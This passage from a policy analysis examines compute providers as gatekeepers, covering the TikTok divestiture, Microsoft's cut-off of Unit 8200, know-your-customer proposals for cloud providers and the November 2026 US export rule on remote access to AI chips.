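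ByteDance eventually gave up most of TikTok's American business. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that a joint venture took over on 22 January 2026, just over a year after the deadline. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX together own 45% of it. ByteDance keeps just under 20%, the threshold at which the law would treat the company as foreign-controlled. The venture licenses its recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and will retrain it on American data. This seems to conflict with the law's ban on any cooperation with the former owner on running such an algorithm, but the law lets the president decide whether the arrangement complies.

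The threat may have had some effect. The deal valued the business at about $14 billion, roughly its annual advertising revenue, and a seller under no legal threat would surely have held out for more. But the pressure to sell came from the prospect of a ban, and it is hard to separate the law's part in that from the president's own bargaining with Beijing.

Oracle's position is odd as well. In January 2025 the law required Oracle, as a host, to refuse TikTok. A year later it was a part-owner of TikTok's American business and the "security partner" responsible for auditing whether that business keeps to the security terms. Part-ownership gives Oracle a more direct stake in the business it audits than Arthur Andersen had from selling consulting to Enron.

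### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The third case involves a state customer, the Israeli military intelligence unit Unit 8200. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published an investigation into the unit, carried out with +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), the investigation found that the unit was using Azure to store and process vast quantities of intercepted phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

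Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy, and said its standard terms prohibited this kind of use. On 25 September it disabled some of the services. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained the decision to staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The reviewers looked at the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open anything the Israeli defence ministry stored on Azure, because Microsoft does not access customers' content in this type of investigation.

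The records still showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services, which Smith said supported parts of the Guardian's account. But a large amount of storage could hold almost anything, and Microsoft could interpret the figures only because journalists had told it what to look for. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside the company had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". The obstacle he described was a promise to customers rather than a technical inability to look, but a knowledge standard would treat the two alike. Unless someone inside Microsoft already knew what the calls were, the company could not have been liable under that standard until the Guardian published.

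The pressure on Microsoft came mostly from publicity and its own staff. The Associated Press had reported in February on the Israeli military's use of Microsoft products, and about a dozen employees lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests, according to The New Arab. Smith justified the decision by citing Microsoft's terms of service and principles, and did not say that the unit had broken any law.

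Microsoft's action was much narrower and slower than AWS's. Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions, and Smith said its cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. The cut-off came fifty days after the Guardian's report, which was long enough for a customer to copy a lot of data. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to AWS, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment, so the move remains unconfirmed. If it happened, the surveillance probably continued with little interruption, and Microsoft mainly ended its own part in it.

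### Who raised the alarm

None of these hosts found the problem by screening its customers. People who could read Parler's posts complained about them, Congress identified TikTok, and journalists with inside sources exposed Unit 8200. A provider hosting a secret training run would have to detect it itself or hope for a leak or a tip from an intelligence agency.

In each case, the decision took far longer than the cut-off itself. A provider that took 50 days to act, as Microsoft did, would already have given the Singapore company more than half of the computing for its model, and the company could finish the model elsewhere. Parler had no comparable task to finish elsewhere, because a website needs a host for as long as it exists. Website cut-offs may therefore overstate how effective refusal would be against a training run. However, Parler needed only ordinary servers, and a large block of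 AI chips may be harder to replace.

The Parler and Unit 8200 cases are known because they attracted publicity, so they can't show that publicity gets hosts to act more reliably than law does. Suppose 1,000 customers are doing something seriously wrong on rented machines, newspapers expose three of them, and the hosts cut off all three. Anyone who follows the news will see hosts act every time, while 997 customers keep their machines. News coverage could also understate how often hosts act, because they may close many accounts quietly, and neither the host nor the customer has much reason to announce it. Cox's record of terminations came out only because music publishers took it to court.

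A law could require providers to publish how many accounts they close, for what reasons and on whose information. These reports would leave out misuse that nobody noticed, so they would not show how often providers should have acted.

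## Proposals to make compute providers check their customers

Most proposals would require compute providers to gather information about their customers, starting with their names, instead of waiting for a complaint or a news report. The proposals differ in which customers they cover, what a provider must do with the information, and what consequences it could face for not collecting it.

### Bank checks for the largest customers

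Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require compute providers to check their customers as banks do, but only customers who use a very large amount of computing. One aim was to close a gap in export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips but not from renting them. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on such rentals, which they thought would take business from American providers and push China to build up its own industry. Renting also leaves the provider in control of the chips, which can't be recalled once they are exported.

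The threshold would be a number of operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. Providers can estimate it from the chip-hours they already bill. If each of the Singapore company's 4,000 chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ in ninety days. But training runs never use a chip's full capacity, and at 40% of capacity the total would be about 1.2 × 10²⁵. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the level of models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to outside estimates. At that threshold, the Singapore company would count as a large customer only if the law counted the operations its chips could have performed rather than those they did perform.

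At that threshold, the checks would have covered only a handful of models in 2023, all from companies with the resources to comply (GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train). Egan and Heim wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, because better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing power. They accepted that the scheme would miss small but dangerous models, including some that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons.

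For a customer above the threshold, the provider would identify the company's legal name, directors and owners, check them against government registers, and ask what the computing was for. It would monitor the customer's overall use for signs that the purpose had changed. It would also report any customer who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The profile might include unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing than leading models need. The government could separately require providers to refuse particular customers.

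Most companies already have the ownership papers because their banks ask for them. The stated purpose is harder to check. Training a model and running a finished one can both use thousands of chips, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which is designed to stop even the provider from seeing the customer's data. Egan and Heim would start with details of the order, such as the number of chip-hours and how the chips are connected. If a customer splits its project among providers to stay below the threshold, they could catch it by sharing information, but they are competitors, and American antitrust law may restrict what they can tell each other.

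On penalties, Egan and Heim point to the early history of the banks' reporting rules. Regulators didn't enforce the rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports, and also to more evasion by customers.

### Four jobs for a provider

Heim and Egan developed the idea with six co-authors in *Governing Through the Cloud*. The paper's four roles for providers can be understood as everyday jobs done by their staff.

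Security staff control who enters the server rooms and watch the network for intruders to prevent the theft of customers' models. Providers already do much of this because customers demand it. These measures are the reverse of gatekeeping because they protect the customer from outsiders, although a stolen model could also harm the public.

Record keeping is mostly automatic. The billing system logs how many chips each customer used and for how long. Nobody has to read the log right away, but the provider keeps it in case investigators later need to trace a model to its maker.

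Under verification, an employee of the provider confirms who the customer is, adds up the computing operations it has used, and compares its use with what it declared. If the Singapore company said it was running a chatbot but its machines appear to be training a model, the employee asks why. According to the paper, providers can probably detect such a mismatch from billing and basic technical data. But without access to the customer's code and data, they can't confirm what data the model was trained on or whether anyone tested it for safety.

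The account manager would enforce the rules by refusing to start a job until the customer shows a licence, or by suspending the account of a customer that has broken them. The paper describes these as predefined actions, so the account manager would not have to decide what is dangerous.

Record keeping and security would suit different liability rules. A fixed fine would work for record keeping, because an inspector can easily prove that a log is missing. A negligence rule would fit security better, because the question there is whether the provider took enough care.

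The proposal would apply the duties even to an AI company that runs its own data centres, so that it couldn't avoid them by calling its use internal. That closes a gap but leaves no independent gatekeeper, because the provider and the customer would be the same company. The government would be relying on that company to report itself and refuse itself service.

### The American rule proposed in January 2024

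The United States came closest to adopting such a scheme with a proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule drew on two executive orders. Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, targeted foreign hackers who rent American machines, use them to attack, and move to new ones before investigators can get a court order. President Biden's Order 14110 of October 2023 added foreign resellers of American computing and foreign customers who train powerful AI models.

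The proposal would have required every American IaaS provider to run a customer identification programme. The provider would have collected each prospective customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and used them to determine who was foreign. It would then have had to verify foreign customers and their owners well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who they were, the same standard that applies to banks. It would have had to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. It would also have needed a plan for accounts it couldn't verify and a way to help lawful customers who failed the check.

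Foreign resellers needed their own programmes, and if a provider knew that a reseller hadn't fixed its failings, it had to drop the reseller within 30 days. But BIS did not count the foreign subsidiaries of American companies as American providers. The Singapore company might have avoided the checks by signing with an American cloud's local subsidiary, unless BIS treated the subsidiary as a reseller.

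Under a separate duty for AI, a provider would have had 15 days to tell the Commerce Department once it knew that a deal with a foreign customer could lead to the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's identity and security practices, the estimated number of operations, the dates of the training run and the type of chip. The duty also covered indirect deals, such as an American company investing in a foreign one partly by giving it cloud credits. BIS left the exact definition of such a model for later, but Order 14110 had set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Singapore company's chips could perform about a third of that number at full capacity, so its run would have gone unreported unless BIS chose a lower threshold.

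A provider that reported a customer did not have to stop serving it. The Commerce Secretary could order providers to refuse a person or a country after finding a pattern of malicious cyber activity. But providers would have had at least 180 days to comply, and the Singapore company's ninety-day contract would have ended three months before then.

Providers could have gained an exemption from the identification duties, though not the AI reporting duties, by persuading the Secretary that they had a good programme for preventing abuse. The programme would have had to look for warning signs in how customers behaved, respond to them, and keep up with new methods of attack. BIS would also have considered whether the provider helped the police and joined a consortium to share information about threats.

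The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. For the Singapore company's contract, that would be about $52 million. Wilful violations could bring a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

### What the industry and consumer groups objected to

BIS estimated that each check would take an operations manager 20 minutes and cost $39. The i2Coalition, a trade association of hosting and cloud companies, replied in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that banks spend between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review. That range came from a survey by Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks, and a bank's review may cover much more than identity. The size of the account matters more than which figure is right, because even $4,500 is trivial beside a $26 million contract, while $39 is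 nearly eight months' revenue from a customer renting a small virtual machine for $5 a month.

BIS was also unsure how many firms it would be regulating. Its estimates ranged from 25 to 1,837, which put the annual cost of the checks between $78,000 and $72 million. The i2Coalition pointed to an industry category with more than 17,000 firms, and argued that the definition of IaaS was loose enough to include blogging platforms and private browsing services. It added that a provider can't know which customers are foreign without checking all of them, since a foreign hacker can claim to be American.

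Some of the rule's supporters wanted it to apply broadly. According to the i2Coalition, the Motion Picture Association read the definition as covering domain registrars, online advertising and payment processors. Film studios presumably care more about copyright infringement than national security, which suggests that once providers hold identity records for national security, others will want to use them for other purposes.

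Several groups objected to the rule on privacy grounds. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) called it a threat to online free speech. The technology think tank ITIF shared the rule's goal but warned in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that creating and sharing customer information would create new privacy risks. These are serious objections to identifying everyone who wants to start an anonymous blog, but a threshold like Egan and Heim's would answer most of them.

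Business groups also doubted that the checks would work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called them ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale and asked the government to revise or rescind Order 13984. The Chamber and the i2Coalition both cited a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which found that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American infrastructure. The committee's members are industry executives, so it was not a neutral source, but its finding is probably right for hacking, since attackers can rent cheap machines under stolen identities. Training a large model, by contrast, requires an expensive contract for months. The BIS rule covered both problems, but the commenters' best evidence concerned only hacking.

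On the AI reports, the i2Coalition argued that providers have no means of monitoring what customers run and no staff who could judge a model's abilities. It wanted to let providers rely on the customer's own certification. That would make the duty easy to meet, but a company training a forbidden model would certify falsely. The claim that providers cannot monitor what customers run also conflicts with *Governing Through the Cloud*, at least for the size of a run.

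The i2Coalition thought the exemption for abuse prevention would be more burdensome than the duty it replaced, partly because the listed warning signs included suspicious identity documents, which a provider could find only by asking customers for documents. The Commerce Department could also revoke an exemption at any time. But the complaint about the exemption's burden is in some tension with the complaint about the cost of checks. If a check really costs $500, a provider with 1,000 new foreign accounts a year would save $500,000 by qualifying, enough to pay for several security analysts. At $39 a check, it would save only $39,000, and few providers would apply. The Institute for Security and Technology took the exemption more seriously in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation*. It also criticised the identification checks, but it was already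 studying with the Cyber Threat Alliance how abuse-prevention programmes and a consortium could work.

### After Order 14110

BIS had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation removed the stated basis for the AI reports and for the duties on foreign resellers. It left Order 13984 in place, so BIS could still have required identity checks on foreign customers.

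The 2024 rule does not appear to be in force. In January 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, drafted a U.S. House bill, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), that would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to issue very similar rules. He would have had little reason to draft it if the 2024 rule were already in force.

### California's SB 1047

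California's legislature passed its own version in August 2024, as part of SB 1047, a bill mainly about the developers of very large AI models. The bill defined a computing cluster as networked machines that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second, about the capacity of 100,000 of the Singapore company's chips. Its duties applied when a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, initially more than 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million.

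The bill would have required the operator to record the customer's identity, source of payment and business purpose, and to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would have had to repeat the assessment each time the customer came back for that much computing, and keep records for seven years. It would also have had to be able to shut down everything the customer was running, though the bill set no general rule on when it had to do so. Unlike the federal proposal, the bill treated American and foreign customers alike, so operators wouldn't have had to work out who was foreign.

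Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost, when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to any duty on compute providers that depends on a threshold, though providers have little else to measure. SB 53, the AI safety law that California adopted a year later, left out the duties on cluster operators.

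### Why a provider may need permission to report

By June 2026 Gottheimer had switched from a mandatory approach to a voluntary one. He and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, introduced the *Cloud Security Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, and it went to the Judiciary Committee on 30 June. According to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, the bill would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers linked to America's adversaries.

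Providers need permission because of the Stored Communications Act of 1986, the privacy law that the bill would amend. It covers companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public over a network, a description that fits cloud providers well. These companies may not volunteer the contents of a customer's files to the government, or even records such as the customer's name and hours of use, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include the customer's consent and emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. A suspected breach of export controls doesn't obviously qualify, and a customer can sue over an unlawful disclosure.

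The restriction on customer records covers only disclosure to governments. A provider may warn a competitor about a suspicious customer, if antitrust law allows, but may not warn the Commerce Department. Some providers might avoid the restriction by including customer consent in their contracts. The restriction could also have been an obstacle to the 2024 rule, because an agency's regulation can't override an Act of Congress.

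Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, said in the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) that it would require providers to verify their users' identity. But the bill's official title mentions only exceptions for notifying the government, and the office of Gottheimer, another sponsor, calls these reports voluntary.

### Looking for misuse or filing forms

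| Proposal | Trigger | Main duty | Maximum civil penalty | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Computing at about GPT-4's level | Identify the customer, watch its use, report high-risk cases | For the government to set | Guidance on sharing information lawfully |
| BIS's 2024 proposal | Any foreign customer; for AI reports, a large model | Identify the customer, report training | $250,000 or twice the transaction | Exemption for approved abuse prevention |
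| SB 1047 | Enough computing for a model covered by the bill | Identify the customer, assess its intent, be able to shut it down | $50,000 at first, up to $10 million for related violations | No safe harbour |
| Cloud Security Act | The provider's own suspicion | None | None | Exception to the privacy law |

None of these proposals makes a provider pay for harm its customers cause. Those with penalties fine providers for skipping a required step, which encourages them to do the cheapest screening that passes inspection.

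SB 1047 would probably have led operators to collect paperwork instead of screening customers properly. In the invented example used earlier, proper screening costs $240,000 per contract. An operator facing a first fine of $50,000 would save money by skipping the screening, even if certain to be caught. It would do better to ask customers what they intended to do and file their answers.

With $52 million at stake, the penalty in the 2024 proposal was large enough to make the same screening worthwhile if the chance of a penalty were above 0.5%. But the penalty would mostly have applied to missing paperwork, and a provider that verified a shell company's genuine documents would have complied. A requirement in the annual certificate came closest to making providers look at what customers did. Each provider would have had to describe the tools it used to detect large training runs, and a provider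 with no tools would have had to admit this to the agency that could fine it. The legal definition of knowledge also included deliberately avoiding the facts. Together, these rules would have been effective against providers choosing not to know what their customers did, provided somebody read the certificates. According to the i2Coalition, BIS expected to need two full-time employees to monitor compliance.

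The exemption would have given providers a better reason to look for abuse, because the Secretary would have judged how well they could detect and respond to it. Egan and Heim's scheme also requires providers to compare what customers do with what they said they would do. With so few customers above the threshold, a regulator could examine each case closely.

The Cloud Security Act would give providers no new reason to check their customers. A provider that reported the Singapore company would risk losing a $26 million customer and would create a record that it knew of the problem. An exception to a privacy law doesn't excuse a provider that keeps serving a customer after reporting it. The bill would mainly help providers that already want to report, which is useful if such providers exist and wrongdoers use them.

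A regulator could make the stricter designs work better by testing providers the way inspectors test whether shops sell alcohol to children. It could set up a shell company with plausible documents, try to rent a few thousand chips, and see which providers asked who owned the company. Fines for failing the test would give providers a reason to screen well, and the regulator wouldn't have to wait for a real customer to do harm.

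## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

Unlike those proposals, the rule that BIS published on 19 November 2026 is in force, and it is the closest thing yet to gatekeeper liability for AI compute. Companies that supply chips to data centres outside the United States, or that run such data centres, now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China or certain other countries. A company that goes ahead without a licence itself breaks the law, whatever its customer does with the machines.

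### Why renting was not exporting

Export controls apply to things that cross borders, such as machines, software and technical drawings. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network wasn't subject to these controls, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The machines stay where they are, and the customer receives only the results of its calculations. Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced chips could therefore still rent them abroad, the gap that Egan and Heim had wanted to close.

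BIS began to narrow this freedom on 13 May 2025, when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS also warned companies that using certain Huawei chips could break American export law. In a policy statement the same day, BIS said that a supplier of American chips might need a licence if it knew that a cloud provider would use them to train an AI model for a Chinese company, and that the model would serve a weapons programme or military intelligence. An American who knowingly supported such training could also be in breach. But a provider can find out where a customer's parent company is based far more easily than whether a model will reach military intelligence, so the policy statement probably affected few contracts.

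A year later BIS had to clarify whether exporters still needed a licence, required since 2023, to supply Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that the doubt arose because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, and BIS then stopped enforcing that rule. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the requirement had remained in force, but until further notice it let data centres keep using chips they had received without a licence. Officials in the Trump administration disputed whether there had ever been a gap, according to a Bloomberg story cited in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), and sellers can't reliably refuse the right customers if the government disagrees about who they are.

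The November rule is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and doesn't depend on the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 and sent to the Senate. The Commerce Department cited the 2018 law as authority to act without first publishing a draft for comment, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

By then Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, had drawn attention to the problem. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that the company is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals with the chipmaker Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. If these suspicions are correct, only shipping the chips to China without a licence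 clearly broke the rules at the time. Renting them out from Singapore may well have been lawful under the 2009 opinion.

### How section 744.24 works

The main part of the new rule, section 744.24 of the export regulations, covers advanced computing chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Export law often exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that this exemption doesn't apply here, so a company can't escape the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server.

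A company needs a licence to export these items, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country if two conditions hold. First, the company has "knowledge" at the time that the items will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country in Group D:5. That group contains the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Second, the computing power exceeds 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of a chip's power. Access through a reseller also counts.

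In the Singapore case, the company's own address would therefore not matter if its parent was in Shanghai. It also wouldn't matter whether the foreign data centre was in Malaysia or Norway. But the rule appears not to cover a data centre in Virginia that buys its chips from an American supplier, because it isn't exporting anything, though a law that controlled remote access itself could cover it.

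The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", so providers can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several connected sites. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest. Separation could put each site below the threshold, but it would make the chips less useful for a large training run.

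The duty continues after delivery. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), if a data centre later starts providing computing power above the threshold to such companies, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer must get a licence. This applies even to an operator that had no part in the original sale. Export law already treats a change in how an item is used within a foreign country as a kind of transfer, so the requirement can apply even if the chips don't move.

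Data centres that were providing this much computing power before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions". A 90-day contract that began the day before publication would end just before the deadline, so the provider could apparently finish it without a licence.

Section 744.24 makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. To apply the exception, someone has to establish what the customer is doing with the chips, whereas the rest of the section is mainly about who the customer is and how much it rents.

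The rule also requires a licence rather than imposing a ban. BIS will consider applications case by case, so the government decides whether a known Chinese customer is acceptable. This divides the work better than the 2025 warning, which left suppliers to judge whether a model had a military purpose. It resembles the airline system, in which the carrier identifies the passenger and the Home Office tells it whether that passenger may travel.

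### How many chips it takes

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. A customer therefore crosses the 12,000,000 threshold with 758 H200s, or about 95 servers of eight chips each. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them are enough.

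If the Singapore company's 4,000 chips were H200s, their combined TPP would be about 63 million, more than five times the threshold. At the assumed price of three dollars per chip per hour, renting even 758 H200s for ninety days would cost about $4.9 million, which is enough to justify a serious check.

The threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at once, but not for how long. A Chinese company that rented 750 H200s would stay below the limit however long it kept them. At 40% of capacity, those chips would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, nearly half of outside estimates for GPT-4. They could complete the Singapore company's project in 480 days instead of 90. The threshold therefore slows a patient customer without stopping it, although a model that takes 16 months to train may be well behind its competitors when it is finished.

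Whether an operator crosses the threshold also depends on whose computing power counts towards the total. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies". If the total covers all of a data centre's Chinese customers, ten unrelated companies with 80 H200s each would put the operator over the threshold, even though none of them could train a leading model quickly. Morrison Foerster expects industry comments to focus on the threshold and how computing power is added up.

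### Sellers check data centres, and data centres check tenants

The rule makes gatekeepers of chip sellers and data centre operators. A seller has to ask who runs the data centre and whom it will serve, and the operator has to ask the same about its tenants. Both must carry out "robust due diligence", which includes looking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the listed countries. This search is wider than the licence test requires, since a Chinese investor with a 10% stake doesn't make a company's ultimate parent Chinese.

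Having two gatekeepers helps most when one of them is dishonest. If the suspicions about Megaspeed are correct, a duty to check its tenants would have achieved little, because Megaspeed would already have known who they were and wanted their business. Its supplier could still have refused to sell. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, $12 billion would buy 400,000 chips, more than 500 times the number of H200s needed to cross the threshold. A seller can be expected to visit a customer that large, ask to see its contracts and find out where its income comes from. But the seller has a great deal to lose by refusing such a customer, as Arthur Andersen's partners had a great deal to lose by refusing Enron.

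The seller's knowledge also goes out of date. The seller is liable only if it knew about the prohibited use at the time of the sale, when a new data centre may not have any tenants. If the operator signs up a Chinese company a year later, the operator needs the licence, and the seller is not liable unless it knew about the plan. If a reseller sits between the data centre and the tenant, the data centre has to rely on the reseller's answers too.

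A second part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's tenants are. BIS considers these five countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, meaning that chips end up with people who aren't allowed to have them. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, which it must do monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A data centre in these countries without an American parent therefore needs permission before it can receive any covered chips, which makes it much harder for a newly registered shell company to go unnoticed. The requirement also burdens lawful local operators and gives their American competitors an advantage.

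### What counts as knowing

Under export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts it knows or deliberately avoids learning the facts.

Suppose the Singapore company tells the provider that it belongs to a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, but won't say who owns the holding company. If the provider signs anyway, BIS could well argue that it deliberately avoided the answer. But if the provider's form had asked only for a name and address, there would have been no refusal to ignore. BIS's long-standing guidance tells exporters not to "self-blind" by discouraging customers from volunteering information. It also says they have no duty to check what customers tell them unless there are warning signs or a specific rule requires it. Under that guidance, a provider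 that asks very little is in a fairly safe position.

The new rule's duty of due diligence should make it less safe for providers to avoid learning about their customers. The licence requirement still depends on knowledge, so a provider that makes no checks and learns nothing might not have needed a licence. But BIS could treat a decision to skip required checks as deliberate avoidance of the facts. If that argument succeeds, the knowledge standard will work much like a negligence rule, and providers will lose most of the benefit of not looking. If it fails, the duty will have little force against a provider that asks customers few questions and has nothing suspicious on file.

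"High probability" also has no numerical threshold. A provider may know from experience that three in ten companies with hidden owners turn out to have a Chinese parent. It is hard to say whether a provider that accepts one of these companies has "knowledge" of a Chinese parent, so a cautious provider will refuse all ten. The rule makes this choice less stark, because a provider that finds a Chinese parent can apply for a licence and may keep the customer. How much this helps will depend on how quickly BIS decides, since a customer in a hurry may not wait.

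### Penalties and the sanctions cases

The maximum penalties are close to those in BIS's 2024 proposal. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations carry the same criminal fines and prison terms as in the proposal. BIS can also bar a company from receiving American exports.

If the 4,000 chips cost $30,000 each, the seller made a $120 million sale and could owe up to $240 million. It isn't clear whether the value of the provider's transaction is the price of the chips or the rent. If it is the rent, the maximum is again $52 million, and a provider that expected to make $2 million from the contract should refuse it if the chance of paying the maximum seemed higher than about 4%.

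Companies seldom pay the maximum, as two settlements under American sanctions law show. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces these sanctions, and civil liability is strict, meaning OFAC doesn't have to prove that a company knew it was dealing with a forbidden customer. In 2020 Amazon agreed to pay $134,523 over sales to people in places such as Crimea and Iran, and to people on sanctions lists. Its screening software had missed, among other things, an address in "Krimea". The sales, mostly of low-value retail goods and services, were worth about $269,000, and the legal maximum penalty was over $1 billion.

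Microsoft's case is closer to renting out computing. In 2023 it agreed to pay OFAC and BIS a total of about $3.3 million. OFAC had identified 1,339 apparent violations involving $12.1 million of software and services, many of them supplied to customers in Russia. Microsoft often sold through resellers and didn't get complete information from them about the final customers. Its screening also missed names written in Cyrillic or Chinese characters, and companies that weren't on the sanctions list but were owned by someone who was. Under a knowledge standard, Microsoft might have had a good defence for many of these sales, because it didn't know who the customers were. Strict liability removed that defence and gave Microsoft a reason to demand better information from its resellers.

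The payments were small because both companies reported themselves and OFAC judged neither case egregious. Amazon paid half the value of the sales, and Microsoft paid OFAC about a quarter. A quarter of the Singapore contract would be $6.5 million, so a provider making $2 million from it would expect to profit unless it thought the chance of having to pay was above 31%. Such discounts encourage self-reporting, which the British penalties for lorry drivers failed to do, but they also make strict liability much milder than the written rule suggests.

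Losing access to American chips is probably a stronger threat to a large data-centre operator than a fine. It works even on a foreign company with few assets an American court could seize, provided the company needs the next generation of chips to stay in business. It won't deter an operator that plans to fill one building with chips, rent it out for two years and close.

### Support, doubts and open questions

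The House vote suggests broad support for the aim, and the rule is less extreme than the complete ban Egan and Heim had opposed. Case-by-case licences could allow some of that business to continue, but BIS could still impose a near-ban by refusing almost every application.

The press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The officials who must interpret and enforce the rule did not write it, though that doesn't make the rule worse.

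Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gives no country-by-country evidence for its choice of five countries. It also questions how much new licences can achieve compared with better enforcement of the old rules. The second point is more serious. A missing shipment leaves customs records and an empty rack, but a rented chip looks the same whoever is using it. American inspectors would need to see customer contracts in foreign data centres, which they can seldom do without the host government's help. The rule tries to secure this help by threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter controls on the chips they receive.

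The rule's treatment of earlier projects may cause trouble sooner. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. If BIS now considers some of those projects unlawful, despite its earlier advice, an operator applying for a licence by February would have to give a description of its services that might be used as evidence against it. Some operators may prefer to end the contracts quietly. That would serve the rule's purpose, but BIS would learn less about who had been renting the chips.

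The Stored Communications Act may also restrict an American provider from naming a customer in a licence application. The Cloud Security Act would relax that law only for reports of suspected misuse, so providers will probably need the customer's consent.

BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold, the way it adds up linked data centres or the scope of the recommender exception. Existing providers need licences within 29 days of that date, so many will have to apply before they know whether BIS will revise the rule. If BIS refuses a licence, the applicant can appeal within the Commerce Department, but the 2018 Act exempts most such decisions from ordinary court review. The applicant is the seller or the data centre, so a tenant that BIS has wrongly identified as Chinese-owned has no obvious way to contest the decision and may never see the evidence.

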